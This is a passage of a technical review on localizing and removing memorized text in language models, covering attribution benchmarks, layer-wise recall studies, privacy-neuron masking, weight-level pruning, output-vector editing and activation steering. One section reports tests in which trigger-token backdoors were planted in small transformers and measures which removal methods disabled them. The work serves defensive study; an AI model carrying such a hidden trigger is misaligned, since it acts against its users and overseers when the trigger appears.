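In the tests with planted sentences, all the methods were also biased toward the bottom layers, giving neurons there higher scores even though the planted neurons were equally likely to be in any layer. When Chang and colleagues ranked all neurons in one list instead of layer by layer, recall usually fell, for example from 46.4% to 28.7% for Hard Concrete on Pythia-6.9B. High attribution scores in the lower layers are therefore not enough to show that memories are mainly stored there.

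### Imprecise methods or shared neurons

Related passages tend to be damaged together. In GPT2-XL, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one postal address also harmed recall of other addresses. The same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible, and a small set of neurons mattered for both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. The other methods produced similar patterns.

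Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the model really uses the same neurons for related texts. They found web pages that collect famous quotations from several books and poems, so GPT2-XL may have learned some of these texts together.

One reason to doubt the five methods is that their formulas use only the target passage, so nothing lowers the score of a neuron that the model needs for every address, like neuron R in the green-door example. Maini and colleagues subtracted the average loss on other training images for this reason. A method that compared one address with another might find neurons that matter for only one of them. Because all five methods lack this comparison, their agreement is weak evidence of sharing.

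Evidence for sharing comes from attention heads. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied models from six families. They replaced the output of one head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how much of a memorized passage changed. (Their printed formula counts unchanged tokens, which would give the important heads the lowest scores, presumably a misprint.) They then listed the top 20% of heads for each passage and measured the overlap between lists by dividing the number of heads on both by the number on at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 11%.

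In Pythia-12B, the average overlap was 68% between passages from the same domain, such as program code, and 15% between domains. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo-3, the figures were 97% and 22%. But related texts may share heads whether or not the model has memorized them. In an analysis that did not involve memorized text, *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons for different subjects and found more overlap between similar subjects in the middle layers. Comparing memorized and unmemorized passages from the same domain would show how much of the overlap is related to recall.

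The model also affects how much damage a removal does. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three removal algorithms fixed and varied only the model. For the same amount of forgetting, models with less entangled internal representations retained more of what they were supposed to keep. Better methods alone may therefore not eliminate the damage.

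Both explanations are probably partly right. Two addresses could share neurons for the format of an address and use different ones for the street name. One could test the methods by planting two addresses in separate, known neurons of the same model. If a method used to find one address also selected the other's neurons, the method would be inaccurate. INJ can't test this because each copy of the model contains only one planted sentence.

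### Limits of the two benchmarks

Planted sentences are ordinary English, unlike canaries, which seem easier to remove than natural text. But they may still differ from naturally memorized text. The training that plants them changes only what a neuron adds to the stream, not the inputs that activate it, whereas original training can change both. Planting also spreads each sentence over random neurons and uses no other text, so it does not penalize damage to the model's other abilities.

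Some of the planted neurons may not help the model recall the sentence, and a method that correctly leaves them out loses points. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the methods' recall scores were higher when the sentence was planted in 0.1% of the vectors than in 1%, perhaps because the model needed nearly all of the smaller set.

The deletion benchmark avoids these problems, but it can't show that a method has found the only neurons that matter. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that small sets of neurons associated with false answers could predict and change that behaviour, but failed stricter tests of whether the location was unique. Likewise, a different set of 2,500 neurons might erase the same passage just as well.

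Both benchmarks also leave out attention, although recall may depend on it. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, most of the weights whose removal stopped recall were in attention layers. With a single head in its first layer zeroed, Pythia-1B could still recite only 6 of 64 passages, though the same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more. The passages were not chosen to be related, so this head probably does something that recitation in general requires, and disabling it doesn't show that it stores any of them.

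### Newer benchmarks

A broader comparison of localization methods appeared in 2025. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, tested methods on four tasks and five models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used this benchmark, describes the scoring. A method ranks the parts of a model, and the score is the area under a curve that shows how faithfully the top-ranked parts reproduce the model's behaviour as their number grows. With D for how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one, the faithfulness of the top k parts is

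F(k) = (D(k) − D(0)) / (D(all) − D(0))

To compute D(k), the researcher keeps those k parts and replaces the states of all the others with those from a different prompt. Learned masks and attribution methods did best, which fits the strong results for masks in INJ and DEL.

A practical drawback of learned masks is that the strength of the penalty determines how many neurons they keep. Chang and colleagues found that both of their mask methods were sensitive to such settings. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) removes the penalty. At each training step, the method draws a random k and keeps roughly the k highest-scoring parts, so it learns one ranking for all sizes. It leads the MIB leaderboard with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. Scores can be this high because they are based on faithfulness, which can exceed 1 when the selected parts favour the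 right answer more strongly than the whole model does. MIB tests abilities such as arithmetic and answering multiple-choice questions, so the lead may not carry over to memorized passages.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also use planted content, but they train on it alongside ordinary text. They took texts about fictional people, with email addresses, phone numbers and other details, from an existing collection and added template-based questions and answers. They divided 1,200 of these people into six groups and continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. Text about one group could change only that group's random 5% of the weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. With 1% or 2% per group, the models did not memorize the details reliably. This doesn't contradict INJ's success with 0.1%, since those weights had to store only one sentence,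 while each group here contains 200 people.

Boglioni and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods. The localization score is the probability that a random planted weight shows more sign of targeted change than a random unplanted one, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, two methods scored 0.500. The third, SimNPO, scored 0.515, although it reduced the share of correctly recalled tokens to 17.7%. A method given the locations of the planted weights scored 0.915. An unlearning method can suppress an answer without concentrating its changes on the weights that learned it.

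These scores do not show how well the five attribution methods work, because Boglioni and colleagues did not test those methods, and their design would put them at a disadvantage. They scattered the planted weights individually, so every neuron contains about the same share, and a method that selects whole neurons could hardly beat chance. In preliminary tests, they also planted content in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized it about equally well. A benchmark built that way would test neuron-level methods more fairly, and it could also include attention heads.

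## Which parts of a language model does verbatim recall pass through?

Verbatim recall depends heavily on a language model's lower layers, but bypassing attention in the top layers also stops it and does less harm to the model's other abilities. Dentan and colleagues point out that these findings seem to conflict. The conflict is smaller than it appears, because reciting a passage takes dozens of correct tokens in a row, and a disturbance at any point can break the sequence.

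### Rare words in the prompt

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data and counted how many of the next 50 it reproduced before its first mistake. It reproduced all 50 for 442 paragraphs. As controls, they used the 12,422 paragraphs where it got at most ten tokens right.

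They then replaced one prefix token at a time with a random one. Changing a single early word could have a large effect. In a newsletter's sign-up notice, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the suffix, lowered the count by 45. On average, however, such changes disrupted memorized paragraphs less than the model's own continuations of the controls.

The count also exaggerates some disruptions because it stops at the first mismatch. In one of the paper's examples, a changed prefix made the model write "03" instead of "three actions" and then reproduce the rest of the notice as before. The count for this paragraph would fall from 50 to 0 even though nearly all of the text was unchanged.

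To find the layers involved, Stoehr and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the suffix. Memorized paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, since the model already predicts them well, but relatively more of the gradient was in the lower layers. Paragraphs that the model recited in part fell in between. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite pattern, but the text and a more detailed plot agree on this one.)

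Gradients alone are an unreliable guide to location, as Dankers and Titov found with wrong labels, so Stoehr and colleagues also changed the weights. They trained the model to minimize

−L(memorized paragraph) + D(controls)

where L is the loss on the suffix and D measures how far the model's predictions for the controls have moved from the original ones. They took ten training steps on only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for this objective. This removed more of the memorized text, and changed the controls less, than ten steps on all the weights. Training a random 0.1% did not work at all. Teaching the model a different continuation was harder than making it forget, and the selected 0.1% did about as well at this as the full set.

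Changing a small set of weights is therefore enough to suppress recall, but those weights do not necessarily contain the text. The controls protect weights that the model needs for all text, but not weights that it needs for recitation in general, because none of the controls is a passage the model can recite.

Attention head 2 in layer 1, counting from zero, stood out in several of these analyses. Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens of each prefix by how common they are in the training data and added up the attention each head gave to every rank. For this head, attention and frequency had a correlation of −0.97, so it takes most of its information from rare words such as "Washington" or "Subscribe". The researchers suggest that the model may combine a paragraph's rare words into a signature and use it to look up what comes next.

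The idea fits the effect of changing "email". But the correlation covers all the paragraphs, memorized or not, so the head may pick out rare words in any text, and recall may be just one use of that. Activation patching also pointed to other components.

### Starting a recitation and continuing it

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, searched the same model for the connections between heads and feed-forward layers that matter for starting a recitation and for continuing one. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model recited perfectly and shortened the prompts until the recitation broke off. This located the point where one more token determines whether the model recites the passage or writes something else. They then ran the search using a fast approximation of activation patching.

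Starting a recitation required 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, while continuing one required as few as 14. Replacing the signals on the 141 connections with those from another prompt also disrupted recitations already under way, reducing how often the memorized token was the model's first choice from 97% to about 13%. The 14 connections for continuing accounted for only 41% of the effect on starting. Lasy and colleagues hypothesize that a small circuit triggers recall and is easy to disrupt, while the stored text is spread through the model and is harder to change.

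The prompt pairs make the small circuits hard to interpret. In one pair for the continuing task, the first prompt ends with "is a Pakistani field", where the memorized next word is "hockey", and the second ends with "is a Pakistani politician". Replacing information about "field" with information about "politician" would make "hockey" unlikely in any model of English. The 14 connections may therefore only pass on the last word.

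Two other results support this doubt. The circuits performed poorly when Lasy and colleagues replaced the signals with zeros or averages instead of signals from the paired prompt. Disrupting the 14 connections also stopped recall of program code and web pages, but copying the original signals back seldom restored it, so stopping recall apparently takes much less specific information than producing it.

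### How training writes a passage and overwrites it

Tracing signals in a finished model does not show which layers learned a passage. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, by Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, addresses this with versions of Pythia models saved during training. The models have between 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they chose 128 passages in four groups of 32. The model could recite two of the groups, one with more than five copies of each passage in the training data and one with at most five. The other two groups had similar numbers of copies, but the model could not recite them.

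At each saved version, the researchers simulated one training step on a batch that included the passages. They then split the change in a passage's loss into the effects of the passage itself, of the other training texts and of weight decay. Each effect is a product of three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how steeply the passage's loss changes as the weights change, and update size is how far this part of the step moves the weights. Alignment is 1 if the weights move in exactly the direction that lowers the passage's loss fastest, 0 if the movement doesn't affect the loss, and −1 if they move in exactly the direction that raises it fastest.

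As an invented example, suppose the sensitivity is 2. A copy of the passage moves the weights by 0.1 with an alignment of 0.3, which lowers the passage's loss by 0.06. The other texts in a step move the weights by 0.2 with an alignment of −0.01, which raises the passage's loss by 0.004. Fifteen steps without another copy would undo what the model learned from that copy.

The table gives the results for the 1-billion-weight model through most of training.

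| Passages | Copies | Alignment with own update | Alignment with other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | 0.3–0.4 | increasingly negative |
| Recollected | up to 5 | about 0.25 | near zero |
| Not memorized | either | about 0.18 | near zero |

For both kinds of memorized passage, sensitivity and alignment with the passage's own update were highest in the lower layers. Opposition from other texts was also concentrated there, in the first four layers, and weight decay added to it. Eichin and colleagues conclude that ordinary training constantly overwrites heavily duplicated passages, so the model retains them only if they keep appearing in training. Rare passages that it memorizes are hardly affected by other texts and don't need to reappear. The overwriting was weaker in larger models, which may help explain why they memorize more.

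Repetition may also explain the opposition. Towards the end of training, the pushes on the weights from all examples roughly cancel out. A passage with many copies pushes often, so the rest of the data must push in the opposite direction. There was no such opposition to the duplicated passages that the model did not memorize, which counts against this explanation, but the recited passages may have had far more copies.

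The result for rare passages also calls for caution, because Huang and colleagues traced many apparently rare memorized texts to near-copies elsewhere in the data. The simulated steps used only 1,024 other sequences, which would seldom include a near-copy, so they could miss reinforcement that happened in the real training. The simulation also leaves out the optimizer's momentum, the part of each step carried over from earlier ones, because Pythia's developers did not release it.

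#### Setting the influential weights to zero

Eichin and colleagues added up these influences for each weight and used the totals to choose which weights to set to zero in their removal test. In the 1-billion-weight model, when they used influences from only the first 2,000 training steps, setting 0.02% of the weights to zero nearly eliminated exact recall in the finished model. With influences from later in training, the 0.002% reported earlier was enough. The weights that later recall depends on therefore begin to take shape before 2% of training is complete.

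These percentages exclude the input embeddings. Training changed the embeddings more than any other part, but when the researchers set the most influential embedding weights to zero, ordinary prediction broke down along with recall. A large change during training is therefore weak evidence that a memory can be removed from that part.

A similar mismatch appeared within the layers. The memorized passages' alignment with their own updates came mostly from feed-forward layers, but most of the weights the method selected for removal were in attention. This may be because many recitations share components in attention. In support of this, a training step on one recited passage also tended to lower the loss on others, and until about step 20,000 this effect came largely from attention heads in the lower layers.

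The first-layer head whose removal stopped most recall in Pythia-1B could be part of this machinery. Removing it also raised the loss on other text by about 0.25, a 28% rise in perplexity. The experiments all indicate that recall depends on the lower layers. In Huang and colleagues' tests, for example, a few low layers were the hardest to replace with layers that had never learned the passages. None of the experiments shows how much of the passage those layers contain.

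### Interrupting recall near the output

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) bypassed attention in one layer at a time and reached a different conclusion. They made each token position in that layer take information only from itself and left the rest of the layer intact. They tested two GPT-Neo models and four Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion weights, on 15,000 memorized passages for each family.

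In the smallest GPT-Neo model, bypassing a single layer in the last quarter of the network greatly reduced recall but hardly affected scores on general benchmarks. Bypassing an early layer generally reduced the benchmark scores to chance and made the model's text incoherent. The effect on recall was weaker in larger models. But Menta and colleagues also bypassed all the layers in one quarter of a model at once, and exact recall fell almost to zero whichever quarter they chose, though bypassing the last quarter did the least damage.

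They conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorization. However, recall also failed when they bypassed the early layers, so the experiment does not show that the deeper layers store more memorized content. It shows that interrupting recall in the deeper layers does less damage to the model's other abilities.

Their mathematical argument concerns this cost. Up to an approximation error, bypassing attention changes a layer's output for the last token by at most

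(1 + ‖W‖) · M · (1 − α)

where α is the share of attention that the token pays to itself, M is the largest distance between its vector and that of any earlier token, and W is a linear approximation of the feed-forward layer. The next layer can multiply this change by up to (1 + ‖W′‖)(1 + α′), with W′ and α′ for that layer's own values. If ‖W′‖ is 1 and α′ is 0.2, the factor is 2.4. A change in an early layer passes through more layers and can grow more. This may explain why bypassing early layers does so much damage, but it applies to all text and implies nothing special about memorized passages. The formulas are also only upper limits, so the actual changes could be much smaller.

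The benchmarks are also less sensitive to small changes than the recall test. If a bypass independently changes each token with a probability of 3%, the chance of reproducing 50 tokens perfectly is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, whereas a multiple-choice score might barely change. Menta and colleagues also counted matching tokens position by position, and this score fell too. But it can be low even when the output contains most of the passage, because one added or missing word shifts everything after it.

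Removing heads throughout the network can have a similar effect. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* reports that GPT-2-XL, with 729 of its 1,200 heads removed, completed only 473 of 5,540 memorized sequences, while its perplexity on the benchmark used to choose the heads improved slightly. With a different benchmark, the method removed 558 heads, and the model completed 1,133 sequences. The paper infers from the difference between the two selections that recall is spread across attention. But the selections must overlap, since they total more than 1,200 heads, and the shared heads could account for part of the effect.

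The same study measured the gap between the scores of the model's first and second choices of token, before the model converts scores into probabilities. In the full GPT-2-XL, the average gap was 7.7 for memorized text, which makes the first choice about 2,000 times as probable as the second, and 2.0 for other text. Pruning reduced the average gap to 3.9 for memorized text, which makes the first choice about 50 times as probable, and to 1.8 for other text. Even with an average gap of 3.9, a recitation ends at any token where the gap disappears.

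### Whether recall has two stages

*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives an account that could reconcile the results for low and high layers. Haviv and colleagues collected 814 English idioms, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill", whose last word can be predicted only from the whole phrase. GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, completed 364 of them. They applied the model's output step at each layer, as Du and colleagues later did with wrong sums.

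In the lower layers, the right word rose from roughly 6,000th place to near the top of the ranking, while its probability stayed close to zero. In the upper layers, its probability rose steeply to more than 0.6, compared with about 0.2 for the model's predictions on short pieces of Wikipedia text. The "lower" layers here make up more than half of the model's layers, since the first stage lasted until about layer 20 of 36 in GPT-2 large, whereas the rare-word head in GPT-Neo is in the second layer of 12.

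Haviv and colleagues tested the two stages by disabling feed-forward neurons for 100 idioms that GPT-2 medium had recalled. They switched off all but the ten strongest neurons in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the lower layers often changed the predicted word, and always did when they included the first layer. The effect fell sharply over roughly the first ten layers. Disabling neurons in the upper layers seldom changed the word, but it lowered the word's probability. The test used only memorized idioms, however, and the lower layers may be just as important for predicting other text.

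Both sets of findings make sense if lower layers select the next token and upper layers increase its lead over the alternatives. Learning a passage would then mainly require changes in the lower layers. Disturbing the upper layers would reduce the lead but only occasionally change the token. An occasional change hardly matters for the last word of an idiom, but it is enough to break verbatim recall of a 50-token passage. The results of Menta and colleagues would then not imply that the upper layers store text.

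No one has tested the account directly on passages. Haviv and colleagues disabled feed-forward neurons, and Menta and colleagues bypassed attention. Attention might bring passage-specific information from earlier positions into the upper layers. One could repeat the bypass while giving the model the true text before each token it predicts. If the upper layers mainly add confidence, most predictions should stay correct, and the errors should occur where the correct token originally had only a small lead.

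Evidence from other models supports part of the account. Chen and colleagues applied the output step at each layer of 20 models from six families to get token probabilities. Memorized tokens reached higher probabilities than other tokens and became highly predictable well before the last layer. But the probability of the final token rose slowly at first and then sharply in the later layers whether or not the model had memorized the text, so the late rise seems to be a general part of producing output. Recall can therefore depend on the upper layers even if the memorized text is not stored there.

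### Differences between model families

Chen and colleagues also compared which attention heads matter for recall. In Pythia-12B and the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2, the heads that mattered for several kinds of text were mostly in the early to middle layers. In later layers, their number declined steadily in Pythia, while OLMo-2 still had a fair number.

Few attention heads mattered for every kind of text. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo-3, about 1.4% of heads ranked in the most important fifth in all domains. In Pythia, the share fell from 1.56% at 1 billion weights to zero at 12 billion. This is consistent with Eichin and colleagues, who found no single crucial head in the larger Pythia models. Larger models may have several heads that contribute to recall, or use different heads for different texts.

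The average importance of each layer followed a similar pattern in Pythia models of all sizes, with a similarity close to 0.9, and successive generations of OLMo also resembled each other. StarCoder, a family trained on program code, differed most from the rest. The first layers were important in most of the models. In the 1-billion-weight version of the original OLMo, removing a first-layer head changed about 15% of the recited tokens on average. Chen and colleagues measured this only on memorized text, so it doesn't show that the first layers are specific to memory. Removing the same heads might change other text as much.

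Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer. This pushed the model's internal states away from their normal values. The states partly recovered in later layers, but less so for memorized text. They take this as a sign that some components are specific to memorization. But recitation that relied on many ordinary components could be just as sensitive to noise, since an error in any of them might disrupt it.

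The greater sensitivity to noise seems to conflict with Stoehr and colleagues' finding that changing a prompt word disrupts memorized text less than other text. But noise affects every token position at once, whereas changing one word leaves the others intact, and those may be enough for the model to identify the passage. One study also measured the model's internal states, while the other measured its output.

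The type of text may matter as well as the model. Chen and colleagues classified about 75% of the memorized sequences in Pythia-1B as structured text, such as code, compared with 40% in the largest OLMo-2. Eichin and colleagues removed code from their sample, while Stoehr and colleagues kept passages of web-page markup. The detailed evidence on layers also comes from a narrow range of models. Stoehr, Lasy, Eichin, Menta and their colleagues all used GPT-Neo or Pythia, two model families trained on the same collection of text, the Pile.

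## Does removing neurons remove the memory?

Switching off or rewriting selected neurons often stops a language model from reciting a text, but this rarely proves that the text is gone. The model may still recite it when given a different prompt, or the change may block the recitation without altering what the model stored, as removing neuron R does in the green-door example.

### Switching off privacy neurons

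Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, adapted the knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues to private data. They trained BERT on emails from the energy company Enron, which became public during a legal investigation, until the model had memorized phone numbers and names. A phone number spans several tokens, so they scored each feed-forward neuron by its effect on all of them:

score(i) = (aᵢ/20) · Σⱼ Σₜ P′ₜ(jaᵢ/20) / Pₜ(jaᵢ/20)

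Here aᵢ is the neuron's normal activation, Pₜ is the probability of the number's t-th token as a function of that activation, P′ₜ is its derivative, and j runs from 1 to 20 as the activation rises from zero to normal. Dividing by Pₜ makes the score depend on relative changes, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 counts as much as one from 0.02 to 0.01. To remove several numbers at once, the method switches off the neurons that score highly for most of them.

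Wu and colleagues measured leakage by ranking each real phone number among all possible ones:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

With 1,024 candidates, a phone number ranked first has an exposure of 10, and one ranked 32nd has an exposure of 5. Switching off 200 of BERT's feed-forward neurons lowered the average exposure of 20 phone numbers from 15.7 to 9.8, so they ranked about 60 times lower. Perplexity on other emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. The edited model still ranked the phone numbers about 300 times higher than a BERT model that had never trained on the emails, where their exposure was only 1.6.

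Two of the paper's controls weaken the result further. Switching off 200 random neurons lowered exposure to 12.5, which is more than half of the full reduction achieved, and did not raise perplexity. Much of the effect therefore does not depend on finding the right neurons. The effect also varied with the wording of the prompt. The training emails introduced one group of numbers with "Contact me at", and with that prompt exposure fell by 2.8 points. With "Call me at", "My phone number is" and "You can call me at", it fell by only 0.2 to 0.5. These figures suggest that the chosen neurons mostly connect one phrase to the numbers, although Wu and colleagues describe the method as robust to different prompts because exposure fell for all of them.

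The method also failed on larger sets. For 1,000 phone numbers, switching off 2,000 neurons lowered exposure only from 8.3 to 8.0 and raised perplexity to 3.8.

In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a mask instead of scoring neurons one by one. They used Hard Concrete, one of the mask methods in Chang and colleagues' benchmarks, on two GPT-Neo models. Training alternated between making the model worse at predicting private details, such as names and email addresses, and keeping it good at predicting the training text as a whole. The second goal discouraged masking neurons that the model needs for other text, and none of the five methods in those benchmarks had such a goal. A penalty kept the number of masked neurons small.

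In the 1.3-billion-weight model, the mask lowered accuracy on private details in court cases from 63.3% to 20.0%, and accuracy on other information from 80.0% to 74.7%. In the 125-million-weight model, accuracy on other information fell further, from 59.1% to 50.2%, while accuracy on private details fell from 31.9% to 18.1%. Bringing accuracy on private details close to zero required masking about 3.5% of the neurons, but general accuracy began to fall at 2%.

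Chen and colleagues call the neurons specific, meaning specific to a category. Masks for two different sets of dates overlapped heavily, while masks for different kinds of detail overlapped less. The masks could therefore mark neurons that help the model produce names or dates in general. Two sample outputs are consistent with a model that has become worse at producing any name. When asked for the name that belongs to an email address, the masked model repeated a name from earlier in the prompt. In a court case, it wrote "the" where the witnesses' names should have been.

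The two studies also locate private data in different places. Wu and colleagues found most of the neurons they identified in the top three of BERT's 12 layers, while Chen and colleagues found theirs spread almost evenly across GPT-Neo. Both could be right, since the models differ. But leakage fell in both studies, so we can't use the drop to tell whether one of them is wrong about the location.

### Removing individual weights

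A neuron has thousands of incoming and outgoing weights, and perhaps only a few of them matter for a given text. BalancedSubnet, which Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, therefore learns a mask over individual weights. The mask marks weights that the model needs for the memorized sequences, and training penalizes marking those it also needs for other text. Because a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, training treats the mask as continuous when computing gradients. The method then sets the marked weights to zero.

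Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 methods in small four-layer transformers, some trained on number sequences and others on Wikipedia. They planted altered sequences in the training data, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 14, where the rule requires 12 instead of 11. A model has memorized such a sequence if it continues the normal beginning with the altered ending. The table shows some of the results.

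| Method | Number sequences: recited | Number sequences: accuracy | Wikipedia: recited | Wikipedia: perplexity | Wikipedia: extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 97.0% | 13.1% | 56.9 | – |
| Penalty on large singular values | 0.1% | 96.8% | 16.5% | 57.6 | 40 min |
| Skipping examples with high loss | 12.0% | 95.3% | 12.9% | 57.3 | 197 min |
| Example-tied dropout | 0% | 41.6% | 0% | 2,577 | – |
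| Fine-tuning on corrected sequences | 0% | 87.8% | 0% | 74.8 | 5 s |
| Fine-tuning on other data | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 51.7 | 61 min |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1% | 96.1% | 0% | 57.2 | 93 s |

The three methods below the first row are regularizers, which change the original training. They either left most of the memorized text in the Wikipedia model or ruined the model. Fine-tuning only on the corrected sequences was quick but damaged the model. Fine-tuning on the rest of the data removed every altered sequence and improved the Wikipedia model, probably because it gave the model more training.

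Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that BalancedSubnet does best, but its advantage over fine-tuning on other data is speed. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded its quality of removal in these tests, without locating where the memorized content was stored. An hour of training is practical for a small transformer, but the equivalent for a large language model may not be.

A harder test used backdoors, which are trigger tokens that make the model repeat one fixed token. All five neuron-based methods left every backdoor in the Wikipedia model working. BalancedSubnet, which removes single weights, disabled them all but raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9. Most of the other methods that remove single weights left more than 90% of the backdoors in place. An earlier version of BalancedSubnet, without the penalty for marking generally useful weights, left 97% and raised perplexity to 110. The penalty's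 comparison with other text probably matters more than the choice between neurons and weights.

BalancedSubnet also worked in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, it lowered the share of recited passages from 89.3% to 6.5%, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. In Pythia-2.8B, the model still recited 9.1% of the passages, and perplexity was 23.0. With Hard Concrete trained without a loss term for other text, it recited 8.7%, but perplexity was 31.8. However, the BalancedSubnet mask does not reliably suppress passages it wasn't trained on, and it did poorly on unseen quotations in the tests of the curvature edit.

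### Rewriting what a neuron adds

Setting a neuron to zero removes everything it adds to the residual stream, including what other texts need. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, leave the neuron's activation alone and change its output vector vᵢ. For one memorized passage, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a token t in the continuation, ignoring very common words and punctuation.
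2. Find up to five feed-forward layers whose output favours t most strongly.
3. In each of these layers, find the five neurons whose contributions are closest to the residual stream after that layer, and keep those whose output vectors push t strongly up or down.
4. Rewrite the output vectors so that the neurons push against t.
5. Repeat at other tokens, starting with those where a small change should have a large effect, until a fixed number of updates is reached.

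For the fourth step, let U be the matrix with one column uₜ for each token in the vocabulary. The product uₜ · vᵢ is the amount that one unit of the neuron's activation adds directly to the token's score. To change this amount by δ, the method adds

Δvᵢ = δ (UUᵀ)⁻¹ uₜ

to the output vector. This comes as close as possible to changing the score of t by δ while leaving all other tokens alone. It can't do so exactly, because in OLMo-7B the vector has only 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The actual change is cδ, where c lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. The method asks for a push against t that is 20 times as strong as the original push in its favour, so the neuron's contribution ends up multiplied by

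1 − 21c

If c is 0.2, the neuron lowers the token's score about three times as much as it used to raise it. If c is 0.03, the neuron still raises the score, by 37% of the original amount.

Hakimi and colleagues tested this on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could continue almost exactly for 20 tokens. They generated 21 continuations of each prefix, including 15 random samples, and counted a passage as recoverable if any continuation closely matched the original. They also collected other texts in which the model had correctly predicted the targeted tokens, and measured how often it got those tokens wrong after the intervention.

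| Change to OLMo-7B | Updates per passage | Passages still recoverable | Targeted tokens lost in other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vectors rewritten, up to 5 updates | 5 | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Output vectors rewritten, up to 20 updates | 19 | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| REVS, an earlier method of the same kind | 376 | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Same neurons as in the first row, set to zero | 5 | 71.9% | 4.7% |
| Random neurons, output vectors rewritten | 5 | 100% | 0.1% |

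The last row shows that the choice of neurons matters. But setting the chosen neurons to zero left 72% of the passages recoverable, so the model could recite most passages without them. Rewriting the neurons works better because it adds a new push against the right token. In the green-door example, neuron N raises all ten digits, and the network doesn't need it for the code. If an engineer rewrote N to push strongly against 7, the network would stop answering 7 for the green door, even though A and B would still hold the code. The network would also avoid 7 in other answers.

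OLMo-7B behaved similarly. With 20 updates, it lost more than half of its correct predictions of the targeted tokens in other texts, while its scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 0.6 points. Those benchmarks rarely depend on the targeted tokens, so the scores barely reflect the damage. The location of the edits also suggests that they block the output. With up to five updates, 91% of the edits were in the last eight of 32 layers and 44% were in the last layer, whereas most experiments on recall point to the lower layers. Hakimi and colleagues say that the method reduces reproduction but doesn't establish that the underlying information is gone.

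The results also depended on how strictly Hakimi and colleagues tested recall. If they had checked only the most probable continuation, REVS would have seemed slightly better than five updates (12.6% of passages recoverable against 14.5%). The choice of passages made an even larger difference. Their first search, which gave the model the true text before each token it predicted, found 6,831 candidates. When the model had to continue from its own output, it reproduced only 634 of them. In an earlier abstract, they had counted all 6,831 as memorized and reported suppressing up to 87.9%.

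A low recovery rate can also come from broken output. One variant of the method, which promotes the end-of-text token, left only 18% of passages recoverable, but 90% of its outputs stopped early. Removing many passages in a row also raised the model's perplexity, which started at 16.6. After 50 passages with up to five updates each, it had risen by 1.3. After 100, it had risen by between 1.5 and 108, depending on the order of the edits.

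The advantage over REVS did not carry over to three other models. In Llama2-7B, for instance, 58% of passages remained recoverable after five updates, compared with 14% after REVS. But REVS did far more damage to that model and more than doubled its perplexity on ordinary text.

### Steering the model away from a recitation

Activation steering changes no weights. While the model runs, it adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer:

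a′ = a + αβv

where v is a direction, β sets the strength and α scales it to the normal size of that direction's activations. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked Gemma-2-9B for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels. In each of 100 runs, they steered with a random feature from a sparse autoencoder, at a random strength between −100 and 100, in layer 9, 20 or 31.

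Recall dropped sharply once the strength exceeded 50 in either direction, and no particular feature stood out. Suri and colleagues take this as support for their method, since any strong push disturbs the recall of memorized text. But if a push in a random direction can stop a recitation, then stopping it is weak evidence of where the text is stored.

The steered model also wrote worse. Steering at layer 31 lowered a score for overlap with human-written paraphrases from 33.6 to 21.9, and steering at layer 9 lowered it to 13.9. Some outputs shifted to the subject of the feature. For example, when asked for the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the model wrote about the word "meow". Suri and colleagues recommend steering at moderate strength in later layers, where the damage was smaller.

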